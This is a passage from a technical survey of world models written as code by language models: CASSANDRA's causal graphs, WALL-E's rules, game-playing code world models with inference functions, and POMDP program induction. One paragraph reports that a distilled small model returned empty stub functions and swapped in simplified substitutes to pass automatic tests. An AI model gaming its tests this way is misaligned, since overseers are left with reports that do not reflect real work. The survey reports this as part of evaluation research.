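A prediction can go wrong in four ways: the code crashes, it forbids a possible action, it allows an impossible one, or it gets the next state wrong. For each error, the language model proposes three repairs, each of which adds, removes or replaces a single function. CASSANDRA picks the repair that helps most with the current transition, but adopts it only if it also improves the average score on a validation set of 300 transitions. A repair that merely memorizes one case will normally fail this validation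 test, which WorldCoder's loop does not include.

Before any repairs, the code correctly predicted in 85.9% of test cases whether an action would succeed. After the repairs, it did so in 94.5%. A version of WorldCoder that Lymperopoulos and colleagues adapted to the same recordings reached 90.5%.

### A causal graph for the random variables

Even with full knowledge of yesterday, today's random variables depend on each other. A day with many customers is usually a day with high takings. CASSANDRA represents these links as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never lead round in a circle. The second factor of the transition probability then becomes a product with one term for each random variable v:

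p(x′ | s, s′, x, a) = ∏ᵥ p(x′ᵥ | parents of v, s, s′, x, a)

The parents of v are the variables with an arrow into v. Each term is a separate neural network. To simulate a day in the coffee shop, the model might first draw a level of satisfaction, then a number of customers given that satisfaction, then the takings given that number.

Finding a good graph is hard because the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, and because data alone cannot determine the direction of every arrow. For instance, p(customers) · p(takings | customers) and p(takings) · p(customers | takings) are the same distribution, so an arrow in either direction fits the data equally well.

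A language model can supply the missing common sense. GPT-4.1-mini first puts the variables into a plausible causal order. Then, for each variable, it chooses the causes from among those earlier in the order, which rules out circles. CASSANDRA samples several graphs like this and improves each of them by simulated annealing. This is a search that makes random changes and accepts some that lower the score, but less and less often as it proceeds. Here a change adds, removes or reverses one arrow. The score is

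J(E; D) = (1/|D|) log p(D | E) − λ₁ |E| / |V|² + λ₂ log p(E | V, L)

where E is the set of arrows, V the set of variables, D the recorded transitions and L the manual. The first term rewards a good fit to the data, and the second is a penalty for each arrow. For the third term, the prompt asks the language model whether the dependencies in the graph are plausible, and p(E | V, L) is the probability that it gives to the answer "yes".

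Lymperopoulos and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 100. The coffee shop has eight variables, so each additional arrow lowers the score by 10/64, or about 0.16. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.01, the score drops by about 460. The language model can therefore effectively rule out an arrow, and Lymperopoulos and colleagues call this a nearly hard constraint. More data would not weaken the constraint, because the first term is an average over the transitions and doesn't grow with their number. If the language model wrongly rates an influence as implausible, the arrow will probably never enter the graph.

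### Learning a distribution from its quantiles

A planner needs the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average, because simulating only average days would never produce the run of bad days that could bankrupt the shop. CASSANDRA therefore uses quantile regression for random numerical quantities. The 0.9 quantile of tomorrow's customer count, for example, is the number that the actual count has a 90% chance of falling below.

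No recording contains this number, since each day shows only how many customers came. But a network will learn it if the training penalizes mistakes unevenly. For a prediction q and a true value y, the penalty (known as the pinball loss) is

- 0.9 × (y − q) if the prediction is too low,
- 0.1 × (q − y) if it is too high.

Suppose 30 customers come. The penalty is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for predicting 20 but only 0.1 × 10 = 1 for predicting 40, which pushes the network to predict high. But raising the prediction by one customer adds 0.1 to the penalty for every day with fewer customers than predicted, and saves 0.9 for every day with more. The two effects balance when nine times as many days fall below the prediction as above it, which makes the prediction the 0.9 quantile. Swapping the weights gives the 0.1 quantile, and equal weights give the median.

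If a network predicts 12, 30 and 70 customers as the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, its forecast includes occasional very busy days that a symmetrical bell curve around 30 would miss. To simulate a day, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and return the matching quantile, interpolating between those the network provides.

### Coffee shop: equal errors, unequal profits

The coffee-shop game lasts 50 days. The player manages supplies of beans and milk, sets prices and tries to make as much money as possible. The networks predict six variables: money, coffee stock, milk stock, customers, satisfaction and cleanliness. They were trained on 90 games played by a simple rule-based player.

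Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared CASSANDRA with three variants. One predicts every random variable independently, one arranges the variables in a chain in random order, and one starts from a random graph and searches without the language model. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors, which weight large misses heavily.

| Links between random variables | Final budget | Error for money | Error for customers |
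|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with language model (CASSANDRA) | 9,951 ± 820 | 128.8 ± 2.5 | 32.6 ± 0.3 |
| None (independent) | 4,853 ± 3,689 | 126.1 ± 3.5 | 37.0 ± 0.5 |
| Graph without language model | 1,670 ± 1,475 | 127.3 ± 3.1 | 31.3 ± 0.2 |
| Random chain | 988 ± 698 | 133.2 ± 1.3 | 30.3 ± 0.1 |

CASSANDRA finished with twice as much money as the independent variant and ten times as much as the chain, although Lymperopoulos and colleagues describe the prediction errors of all three as statistically the same. The customer numbers are an exception, because the gaps there are larger than the stated margins. But the chain predicted customers best and earned the least, so better customer predictions did not lead to more money here.

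Suppose, for example, that the coffee machine breaks down on one day in ten. The repair costs $100, and takings fall from $150 to $50 because the shop can't serve much coffee. If the owner has only $40 in reserve, a breakdown means bankruptcy, so the risk is 10% a day. A model that predicts repairs and takings independently can get both distributions exactly right. But it will combine a repair bill with poor takings on only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of simulated days, so it will put the risk of bankruptcy at 1%. Its average profit will still be correct, and no measure that scores one variable at a time can detect the mistake. In the experiment, the independent variant occasionally went bankrupt, which is why its results vary so much.

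*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proves, for several simple decision problems, that good decisions require an accurate joint distribution, not just accurate predictions of each quantity separately. Earlier, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model's likelihood on one-step predictions does not always correlate with success at the task.

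None of this explains why two of the graphs did worse than no graph. Lymperopoulos and colleagues think those models learned brittle correlations. The rule-based player always behaved in much the same way, so its games must contain many regularities that no longer hold when a planner acts differently. Planning can also make such errors worse. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, for instance because the model predicts an unrealistic profit there.

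The coffee-shop budgets are evidence only for the random half of CASSANDRA, because the true simulator supplied the deterministic effects in all the planning tests in this game. A mistake in the written code therefore could not have hurt the agent's results.

### WALL-E: a language model with rules to check it

CASSANDRA's main competitor in the theme park was WALL-E (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which divides the work very differently. In WALL-E, a language model predicts whether an action will succeed and what the next state will be. Rules written in Python then check the predictions and override any that contradict them.

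The rules come from comparing the language model's predictions with what happened. In each round, a language model writes rules in English about when an action fails, revises them using new data and translates them into Python. An ordinary program then tests the rules on the recorded transitions. It deletes any rule that gives a wrong result and selects a small set from the rest that corrects as many of the language model's mistakes as possible.

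One of the rules for the game Minecraft makes mining fail if the player doesn't have the tool. In simplified form:

```python
def has_tool(state, action):
    if action["name"] == "mine":
        return action["tool"] in state["inventory"]
    return True
```

A reader can tell from the code what this rule will do. Another rule requires the tool to be suitable for the material, and its code calls a language model at run time to check this. A reader can tell that unsuitable tools fail, but not which tools the model will classify as unsuitable.

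The rules made a large difference in Minecraft. An agent without a world model completed 37% of the test tasks. Adding a language model as the world model raised this only to 38%, and adding the rules to the world model raised it to 69%. An agent with the rules but no world model completed 61%, so most of the improvement did not require simulation.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle chance. Their example is gathering resources at night, which often fails because of hostile creatures but sometimes works. WALL-E learned the rule that gathering always fails unless the light is at its daytime level. It would have deleted this rule if the recordings had included a single success at night, leaving it with no rule about darkness. WALL-E's successor, *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), still predicts with a pretrained language model, guided by symbolic knowledge.

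### Theme park: surviving 50 days

*Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) introduced the theme park. All five CASSANDRA authors also worked on MAPs. The player has a 20 × 20 grid and takes one action each morning, such as building a ride, opening a shop or hiring a janitor. Guests then spend the day in the park. Hungry guests tend to look for food, but which shop they choose is random, and the player cannot observe anyone's hunger or thirst.

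The game was very hard for the language models of the time. In the easy mode, GPT-5 reached 8.8% of the value that expert human players achieved. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also tested whether a world model would help a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano. It scored 0.29% without planning, 0.06% when it planned with WALL-E and 0.96% when it planned with the real simulator. The margins of error are wide, but a perfect world model seems to help, and a poor one may be worse than none.

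CASSANDRA learned from 84 games on seven park layouts. A tree search with access to the real simulator played these games, so the play was good. The networks predicted six important random variables. Lymperopoulos and colleagues ran each agent 36 times on three new layouts and recorded how often it avoided bankruptcy. The last column shows the error on the random variables after rescaling each one to a range of 1.

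| World model | 10 days | 30 days | 50 days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.248 |
| Random chain | 54% | 47% | 47% | 0.249 |
| Independent variables | 90% | 29% | 29% | 0.254 |
| WALL-E with tree search | 66% | 40% | 27% | 0.515 |
| WALL-E with simple look-ahead | 26% | 17% | 8% | 0.515 |

As in the coffee shop, three models with almost the same error had very different results. The independent variant did well for ten days and then mostly went bankrupt. Lymperopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the game's tight margins. A janitor, for example, costs $100 a day and pays off only by making the park cleaner, which makes guests happier and raises revenue. A model that draws cleanliness and revenue independently will simulate many days on which a dirty park earns high revenue.

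Removing the graph brought CASSANDRA down to about WALL-E's level, so the 95% survival rate is mostly due to the graph. The order of the other two variants is less certain, because the chain did better than independent prediction here but much worse in the coffee shop, and these survival rates have margins of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

The comparison with WALL-E was unequal. CASSANDRA predicts about 20 times as fast, and its planner ran 90 rounds of tree search per move and looked three actions ahead. WALL-E's ran only two rounds and looked two actions ahead, even though Lymperopoulos and colleagues doubled its time limit to two hours a game. WALL-E's poor survival rate therefore reflects its slowness, which is a real defect in planning, as well as its bad predictions.

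Survival is also a modest goal, since a player who built nothing would presumably never go bankrupt. Under the rules, a park without rides has no visitors, and only shops and staff have fixed daily costs. Lymperopoulos and colleagues do not report how much the surviving parks were worth, so the test doesn't show whether CASSANDRA ran its parks well or just cautiously. The planner also had human help, as did all the tree-search agents, in the form of fixed rules to always charge the highest permitted prices, place new attractions near the entrance and aim for a set mix of shops.

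CASSANDRA predicted the deterministic numbers less accurately than WALL-E, which goes against CASSANDRA's basic idea, since code should have the advantage there. Its average error was 0.176, or nearly 18% of a variable's range, compared with 0.084 for WALL-E. That is a large error for the half of the model that is supposed to be exact. CASSANDRA did predict all the deterministic categories correctly, compared with 94.4% for WALL-E.

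Lymperopoulos and colleagues don't explain this. A likely cause is the formula for the park's total excitement, which reduces a ride's value by a constant factor with each duplicate. The manual doesn't give the exact formula, and GPT-4.1-mini failed to work it out when it wrote the code for the adapted WorldCoder, which had an error of 0.483. WALL-E doesn't need the formula because its prompt includes five recorded transitions with similar actions, from which a language model can estimate the value.

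The way CASSANDRA scores repairs may add to the problem. It gives full marks to a predicted number that is at least as close to the correct new value as the old value was. If the excitement rises from 10 to 12, a function that predicts 14 scores as well as one that predicts 12.

### Reading the rules and the graph

A reader can check the code half of CASSANDRA line by line, and its small functions make this easier than one long program would. For example, someone who wants to know when the model allows a new ride needs to read only the preconditions for building.

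GPT-4.1-mini's first version of the coffee shop graph did not connect the milk stock to anything. The search then added an arrow from customers' satisfaction to the number of customers on the same day. This arrow adds only the timing to the manual's description of the number of customers as "a direct result of their happiness", though Lymperopoulos and colleagues present it as a discovery that goes beyond the manual.

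The final graph also contains an arrow between the coffee stock and the milk stock, which Lymperopoulos and colleagues admit is spurious. The two stocks presumably fall together because every cup sold uses both. A shop owner would notice the mistake immediately, whereas it would be harder to find in the weights of a single large network. However, neither the data nor the language model's veto removed the arrow.

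This mistake happens partly because the code runs first. Once the model has sampled the number of customers, subtraction should give the remaining stocks. But the code has already finished by then, so the networks have to approximate the subtraction. A second round of code after the networks would make that rule readable again.

The graph shows only links within the same day. Every network also receives yesterday's values, the action and the deterministic variables, so yesterday's dirt may still keep customers away today even if no arrow leads from cleanliness to customers.

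An arrow also doesn't show the size of an effect, or whether it is positive or negative. Only the network's weights encode the shape of each distribution, including how bad the worst days can be. Someone could learn a good deal by plotting the predicted quantiles for a range of prices, but that requires experimenting on the model rather than just reading it. The code doesn't keep the networks' outputs within sensible limits either. In the theme park, 11.7% of CASSANDRA's values for random variables were outside the expected range.

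The planner in the theme park chooses the actions predicted to lead to the most money. A reader can verify which actions the model will allow, but the planner chooses among them using a neural network's predictions, because money is one of the random variables.

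## Inferring hidden cards with written code: game-playing world models

CASSANDRA treats everything the agent cannot observe as randomness. That would not work well in poker, where the opponent's card stays the same for the whole hand and each bet is evidence about it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model write an inference function as well as the game's code. This function takes what one player has seen so far and returns a guess at everything that player has not seen.

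The group works at Google DeepMind and published the paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the rules in English and recordings of five games played with random moves. It writes all the code before play begins. During play, ordinary programs simulate the game, guess the hidden cards and plan the agent's moves, without a neural network.

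### Chance as a player

The programs follow the conventions of OpenSpiel, a library of games for research. OpenSpiel handles randomness by adding a player called "chance", whose moves are the shuffles, deals and dice rolls. Once chance has moved, nothing else is random, so the transition function can be deterministic. Take Kuhn poker, a tiny game in which two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. A simplified transition function might look like this:

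```python
def apply_action(state, action):
    if state["to_move"] == "chance":          # for example "deal K Q"
        _, first, second = action.split()
        return {"cards": [first, second], "bets": [], "to_move": 0}
    return {"cards": state["cards"], "bets": state["bets"] + [action],
            "to_move": 1 - state["to_move"]}
```

In the corridor, the chance player would move first each morning, to determine whether the door is locked, and again after every "forward", to determine whether the wheels grip. A slip then no longer looks like an error, because "forward" followed by "slip" always leaves the robot where it was, so exact matching and the repair loop work again. But the recordings have to include the chance player's moves. Game software can log them easily, whereas a robot has no record of when its wheels slipped unless a sensor detects it.

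Lehrach and colleagues say that the program also supplies the probabilities of chance events, but the functions requested in their prompt only list the possible outcomes. This is harmless for a shuffled deck, where every order is equally likely. But with two dice, there are 21 distinguishable rolls, and any particular double is half as likely as any particular mixed roll. A planner that treated all 21 as equally likely would assign doubles a probability of 29% instead of 17%.

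In backgammon, the learned program predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, but the agent using it won only 15 of 200 games against the same planner using the true game. The paper's text describes the two agents as similarly good in every fully visible game, so it gives no explanation for the losses. Badly weighted dice are only one possible cause.

### A second program for the hidden cards

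The inference function returns a complete list of moves by all players, including chance. For the second player in Kuhn poker, it could be as short as this:

```python
def resample_history(my_card, bets):
    other = random.choice([c for c in "JQK" if c != my_card])
    return [f"deal {other} {my_card}"] + bets
```

To test it, a checker feeds the moves into the transition function one at a time from the start of the game. On each of the player's turns, the simulated observation and the player's move must both match the recording. Any mismatch goes back to Gemini as an error to repair.

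The planner uses these guesses in information-set Monte Carlo tree search. An information set is a group of states that look the same to the player to move, such as "I hold the queen, and my opponent holds the jack or the king". Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations from the current state and spends more simulations on the moves that have done well so far. The information-set version begins each simulation with a fresh guess from the inference function and keeps a single set of averages for the whole information set. Without this pooling, the search could decide to call against a jack and fold against a king, a plan the player can't follow without seeing the opponent's card.

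Lehrach and colleagues' planner ran 1,000 simulations before each move. To value a new position, it either played the game out ten times with random moves or called a third program, also written by Gemini, that estimated the value directly. This value function helped in only two of the ten games.

### A possible hand and a probable hand

An inference function that passes its tests returns histories consistent with what the player saw. The tests do not check how often the function returns each history.

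Suppose you hold the queen in Kuhn poker. Each player has put one chip in the pot and your opponent has bet another, so you can pay one chip for a chance to win three. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold the jack or the king. This opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in four. Bayes' rule gives weights of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the king and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the jack, so the probability that the opponent has the king is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The next table compares four inference functions and gives the value of calling, in chips, relative to folding.

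| How the function chooses the opponent's card | Samples with the king | Value of calling | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the correct proportions | 80% | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 | fold |
| At random | 50% | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1.0 | call |
| Always the jack | 0% | +3.0 | call |
| Always the king | 100% | −1.0 | fold |

All four pass every test, because the player never sees the opponent's card before deciding. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not guarantee the right proportions. They argue that knowing which states are possible still helps a great deal, because what a player has seen usually rules out nearly all of them. They also define the target belief by assuming that opponents choose at random among the legal moves. A bet from such an opponent would give no information about the card, so even an inference function that was perfect by their definition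 would correspond to the second row.

This problem also occurs in practice. Murphy (2026), *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, slides by a co-author, notes that some of the generated programs failed at inference, for example because they didn't shuffle the cards. To filter out such programs, Lehrach and colleagues run a tournament. For each game with hidden information, Gemini writes five versions of the code, and agents built on them play each other, using one of the two agents' programs in place of the real game. Lehrach and colleagues discard any agent whose average payoff is well below the best. The tournament can expose a bad sampler that passed the tests, but it would miss a mistake about the rules that all five versions share.

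They also tried a simpler design, hidden-state inference, in which the function returns only the current state and not the history that led to it. Its test is easier to pass because it checks only one observation, but it can miss errors. In their game Quadranto, two players chase each other on a 4 × 4 grid, and each sees only which quarter of the grid the other is in. If your opponent has just stepped from the right-hand quarter into the left-hand one, it must be in the second column. A hidden-state function could put it in the first column and still pass, because the quarter is correct. A hidden-history function would also have to find a single move that leads there from the right-hand quarter, and none exists.

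### Open deck and closed deck

In what Lehrach and colleagues call open-deck learning, the recordings reveal every card and every chance move once the game is over. The tests can then compare each predicted state, observation, reward and list of legal moves with the recording. POMDP Coder, another system from 2025, also relies on this hidden-state supervision.

Closed-deck learning uses only one player's own observations and actions, so the transition function can't be tested on its own. Instead, a round-trip test checks both programs together. The inference function turns the observations into a complete history, and the game program turns the history back into observations, which must match the originals. Lehrach and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder converts data to a code and a decoder rebuilds the data from it. The round trip includes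 the end of the game, so it also checks the player's final reward. Another test plays random legal moves to check that the program doesn't crash and that a game ends within 1,000 steps.

An incorrect game program can pass the round-trip test if its errors and those of the inference function cancel out. In the extreme case, the inference function could write all the player's observations, in order, into the text of the first deal, and the game program could read them back one by one. This would reproduce the observations exactly, even if the code contained no rules of poker. Gemini is unlikely to do this, because its prompt contains the real rules and requires a function for each part of the game.

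Murphy gives a subtler example. The real game uses a four-sided die, but the program assumes six sides. Every roll in the recordings is between 1 and 4, so the program can reproduce all of them, and no test fails. A planner using it would then spend a third of its simulated rolls on fives and sixes, which never occur. Probabilities would reveal the mistake. Ten recorded rolls have probability (1/4)¹⁰ under the correct program and (1/6)¹⁰ under the wrong one, which is about 58 times smaller. Lehrach and colleagues point out that the probability of any history that passes the tests is a lower bound on the probability of the observations:

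p(observations) ≥ p(sampled history)

They do not use this bound to choose between programs, though some later methods do score programs by likelihood.

### Accuracy in ten games

Five of the ten games have no hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, a larger version of tic-tac-toe and a chess variant with invented pieces. For these games, Gemini needed 17 calls or fewer on average to write programs that passed all training tests, and the programs were right on at least 99.9% of new transitions.

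The games with hidden information are Quadranto, Bargaining, Leduc poker, gin rummy and Hand of War. In Bargaining, two players divide a set of items without knowing how much the other values them. Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds of betting. In Hand of War, players choose cards from small hands and the higher card wins. Lehrach and colleagues invented Quadranto and Hand of War, so Gemini can't have seen them in training.

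Gemini repaired the programs through a tree search of up to 500 calls. The search usually built on versions that passed many tests, but sometimes returned to less explored ones. The next table gives the open-deck results with hidden-history inference. "Training" refers to the five recorded games, "test" to 10,000 transitions from 100 new games, and "online" to the later matches against Gemini.

| Open deck | Transitions: training | Test | Online | Inference: training | Test | Online | Calls |
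|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23.0 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 90.4% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 96.8% | 500.0 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| Hand of War | 100% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 100% | 93.6% | 100% | 144.0 |

With a closed deck, only the inference tests are left:

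| Closed deck | Inference: training | Test | Online | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 100% | 67.4% | 76.0% | 88.2 |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 9.0 |
| Gin rummy | 5.5% | 9.5% | 54.0% | 500.0 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 99.0 |
| Hand of War | 86.3% | 82.1% | 94.8% | 338.2 |

In Bargaining, five recorded games were not enough to produce a correct program when the hidden states never appeared. The programs written in this closed-deck setting reproduced every recorded observation but failed on a third of the new ones.

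The method failed on gin rummy in both settings. For the open-deck version, the paper's text gives a transition accuracy of 84% in training and 79% on new games, with an inference accuracy of about 52%, but its table has 78%, 75% and 54% (59% in training). Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failure to the scoring at the end of a round, in which one player "knocks" and lays out sets and runs of cards, the other adds spare cards to them, and several bonuses may apply. A few recorded games are not enough to get all of these rules right.

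Hidden-state inference scored 95% on gin rummy's test games, against 54% for hidden-history inference. The gap is probably due more to hidden-state inference having an easier test than to it making better guesses. An inferred history must be correct for every earlier turn, and it is also run through a transition function that is wrong a quarter of the time.

### Playing against Gemini

In the matches, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its own moves directly, with the same rules and five recordings in its prompt. The match software did not show it which moves were legal, and an illegal move lost the game at once. Players got no second attempt, co-author Carter Wendelken says in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026). Each cell in the table below gives two results, one with the agent moving first and one with it moving second, over 100 games each.

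| Game | What the figures show | Open deck | Closed deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | average points, agent–Gemini | 8.90–3.31, 8.80–4.73 | 7.03–5.91, 7.07–7.02 |
| Leduc poker | average chips won by the agent | −0.03, 1.55 | 0.57, 0.49 |
| Quadranto | games won–lost | 91–8, 75–18 | 69–26, 71–22 |
| Hand of War | games won–lost | 35–56, 33–62 | 41–42, 54–25 |
| Gin rummy | games forfeited, agent–Gemini | 1–99, 0–100 | 38–62, 76–24 |

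Lehrach and colleagues conclude that the agent beats or matches Gemini in nine of the ten games, with open-deck Hand of War as the exception. Many of the wins were forfeits, including all 200 at backgammon and 189 of the 200 at the chess variant. Connect Four, larger tic-tac-toe and Quadranto are better evidence of good planning, because Gemini's losses in those games mostly came through play rather than forfeit.

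Gin rummy counts as one of the nine successes, with the agent ahead by an average of more than 120 points per game. But every published gin rummy payoff is exactly 123 times the difference between the two players' forfeit rates, so card play contributed nothing to the score. The agent forfeited 94% of its games against the planner with the true game. The closed-deck version forfeited at least 97% of its games even against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Gemini's early forfeits may also explain the surprisingly high online accuracy in the open-deck table, since those matches can't have lasted long.

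In Hand of War, the agent surprisingly did better after learning with a closed deck than with an open one. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that Gemini was free to invent simpler states when it had no recorded ones to copy. Forfeits are a more direct explanation. The open-deck agent lost 118 of its 200 games, 50 of them by forfeit, while the closed-deck agent lost 67 and never forfeited. Excluding forfeits, the open-deck agent lost 68 games, almost the same number as the closed-deck agent.

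### Reading the programs for Bargaining

The paper prints two complete programs for Bargaining, which show details that the accuracy figures don't capture. The open-deck program contains a long list of possible deals, each with the items on offer and both players' private values. In nearly all of them, the whole pool of items is worth exactly 10 points to each player. A good inference function would choose one of the listed deals that match the player's own values.

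Gemini's inference function ignores the list of legal deals and picks a random value between 0 and 10 for each type of item. If the pool has one item of the first type and two each of the others, only 21 of the 1,331 possible combinations give the pool the required total of 10 points. The guessed values make the pool worth 25 points to the opponent on average. Open-deck inference accuracy for Bargaining was still 100%, because the test plays the guessed deal without checking whether it is on the list.

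This weakens the guarantee described earlier. Lehrach and colleagues argue that a history that passes the test must have nonzero probability under the learned game, but a deal missing from the program's own list has zero probability. Passing guarantees only that the transition function accepts the moves and reproduces what the player saw.

The closed-deck program is cruder. It always sets the opponent's values for the three types of item to 3, 3 and 4, so all 1,000 simulations start from the same guess about the opponent's preferences. A code comment gives reproducibility as the reason. The program also makes up a fixed set of 20 deals for the chance player.

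Both mistakes are visible in the code and would take only a few lines to correct. A reader can see exactly what the agent assumes about hidden information but can't tell which offer it will make, because that depends on the outcome of the 1,000 simulations.

### Better tests, smaller models and smaller programs

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* examines how many random games are needed to test an inference function properly. Its test is stricter than the one above because it compares the function's full set of possible states with the true set. In Kuhn poker, 66 random games have a high probability of reaching every situation a player can face. A version of Leduc poker has 576 such situations and would need about 27,000 games. Lehrach and colleagues had five games, so the high accuracy of the Leduc programs must come mostly from the written rules.

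Tests on thousands of random games can miss errors that matter in skilled play. The same paper constructs a small game called Beacon, in which skilled players always reach a late stage that random players rarely reach. An inference function that is wrong only at that stage passed all 8,156 checks, but a player using it lost every game, where one using a correct function would win half. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed the error. Lehrach and colleagues also recorded their training games with random moves, so their tests have the same weakness.

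The paper also tests what happens when a game's description omits a rule. It adds a tie-break to the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues, which decides about half of all games between competent players but only 2.5% of random ones. GPT-5.4 mini coded the rule correctly at the first attempt when the description included it. When the description left it out, neither that model nor the larger GPT-5.4 worked it out from examples. In one experiment, all 12 attempts missed the rule even though the error messages showed the expected result next to the program's own. If this holds more widely, the recordings mainly help correct mistakes in translating the rules into code, and closed-deck learning would work poorly where nobody has written the rules down.

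Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar programs from a much smaller language model. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 23 games and tested it on seven others. They first trained it on programs that Gemini 3 Pro had written and repaired, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic tests. At test time, the model had to write each program in one attempt, without a repair loop.

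The small model's average score over all tests rose from 47.3% to 53.2% after training, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Inference was by far the weakest part. On tests of whether a guessed history reproduces what the player saw, the trained model scored 5.3% and GPT-4o 14.0%. The small model often left the inference function as a stub that returned an empty list, so Serapio and colleagues added a penalty for stubs. Some later versions contained comments that the full logic was too difficult, followed by a simplified substitute. For gin rummy, neither the trained model nor GPT-4o passed any of the tests of the game's rules.

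At Google DeepMind too, according to Wendelken, each step up in model size from the small Gemma models to Gemini 2.5 Pro gave noticeably better world models. The group also looked at Dominion, a more complicated card game, but left it out of the paper because it was harder to handle.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by part of the group, uses a much smaller program that only checks whether a move is legal. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, writes the code. Murphy calls this a partial world model, since it predicts only yes or no instead of the next state. The language model proposes a move and has to try again if the checker rejects it. This prevented all illegal moves in 145 text-based games, and with the checker Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games. The checker needs neither an inference function nor a tree search, but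 a neural network again has to choose among the legal moves.

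## Scoring programs by belief when the state is never seen: Pinductor

Pinductor (2026) learns without ever seeing the hidden state, as in closed-deck learning. But it tracks many guesses about that state at once, and it gives partial credit for near misses instead of requiring an exact match. It builds on POMDP Coder, which had an easier task because it relied on hidden-state supervision.

### POMDP Coder

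In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write all four parts of a POMDP as short programs. One draws an initial state, and the others give the transition, the observation and the reward. The programs use Pyro, a Python library for programs that draw random values from stated distributions.

One of their examples is Tiger, a classic problem with a tiger behind one door and a treasure behind another. The agent can open a door or listen first, and listening points to the tiger's door 85% of the time. In simplified form, the observation program is:

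```python
def observation(state, action):
    if action != "listen":
        return "nothing"
    correct = pyro.sample("correct", Bernoulli(0.85))
    return state.tiger_door if correct else state.other_door
```

People supply ten demonstrations and define the fields of states, actions and observations. The demonstrations include the hidden states, as do the agent's own episodes once they end. These hidden states let a checker test each of the four programs separately.

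The checker measures coverage, which is the share of recorded outcomes that have a probability above zero under the program. It does this by running the program many times and counting an outcome as missed if it never comes up. The missed outcomes go back to the language model, which has up to 25 attempts to repair the program.

Coverage works better than exact matching for the slippery corridor. A program that always advances the robot covers 80% of the tries, while one that sometimes lets it slip covers all of them. But every slip probability between 0 and 1 gives the same coverage. In Tiger, a program in which listening is right only half the time covers the data as well as the correct program, although an agent using it would learn nothing by listening. With the correct figure of 85%, hearing the tiger twice behind the left door raises the probability that it is there from 0.5 to 0.97.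 Curtis and colleagues also tried measures that compare whole distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the language model to interpret. They acknowledge that coverage indirectly rewards distributions that are too broad.

POMDP Coder was tested on the classic problems Tiger and RockSample and on five Minigrid tasks in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. It did at least as well on every task as a language model choosing actions directly, a table of counts from the demonstrations, and a policy that copied the demonstrator. Both the demonstrations and the agent's own episodes helped. No demonstration had shown that lava is deadly, so the agent sometimes walked into it when it couldn't learn from its own episodes. It rarely discovered what a key was for without demonstrations.

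The initial-state programs were the hardest to learn. The transition programs covered every held-out transition. But in Unlock, where the agent must fetch a key and open a locked door, the initial-state programs covered 88% of the training examples and only 24% of the held-out ones. This suggests that some of them had memorized the starting positions from training.

In the last test, a four-legged Spot robot with an arm had to find an apple. In the demonstrations, the apple was always on one of three drawer cabinets in a small room, or on one of five round tables in a large lobby. POMDP Coder's initial-state program learned this pattern, and Curtis and colleagues report that it made the search more efficient than assuming the apple was equally likely to be anywhere. A robot that made that assumption still found the apple in all ten runs in the small room and eight of ten in the lobby. Hidden-state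 supervision was easy here because the apple's position was the only unknown, and finding the apple reveals it. In a more complicated setting, someone would have to label the states, install extra cameras or have the robot explore everything after each episode.

### Following many guesses at once

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden states from the training data. Their method, Pinductor (short for "POMDP inductor"), gives a language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, a description of the task and recordings of actions, observations, rewards and the ends of episodes. The model also receives a list of the fields in the hidden state, but not their values. In Minigrid, the fields are a map, a position, a direction and a carried object. The model writes all four programs in one reply.

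A particle filter then tests the programs against each recording. A particle is one complete guess at the hidden state, such as a full map of the room with the agent at a particular spot. The filter works as follows:

1. The initial-state program draws a set of particles (ten in Minigrid).
2. The transition program applies the recorded action to each particle.
3. The observation program computes what the agent would see in each case.
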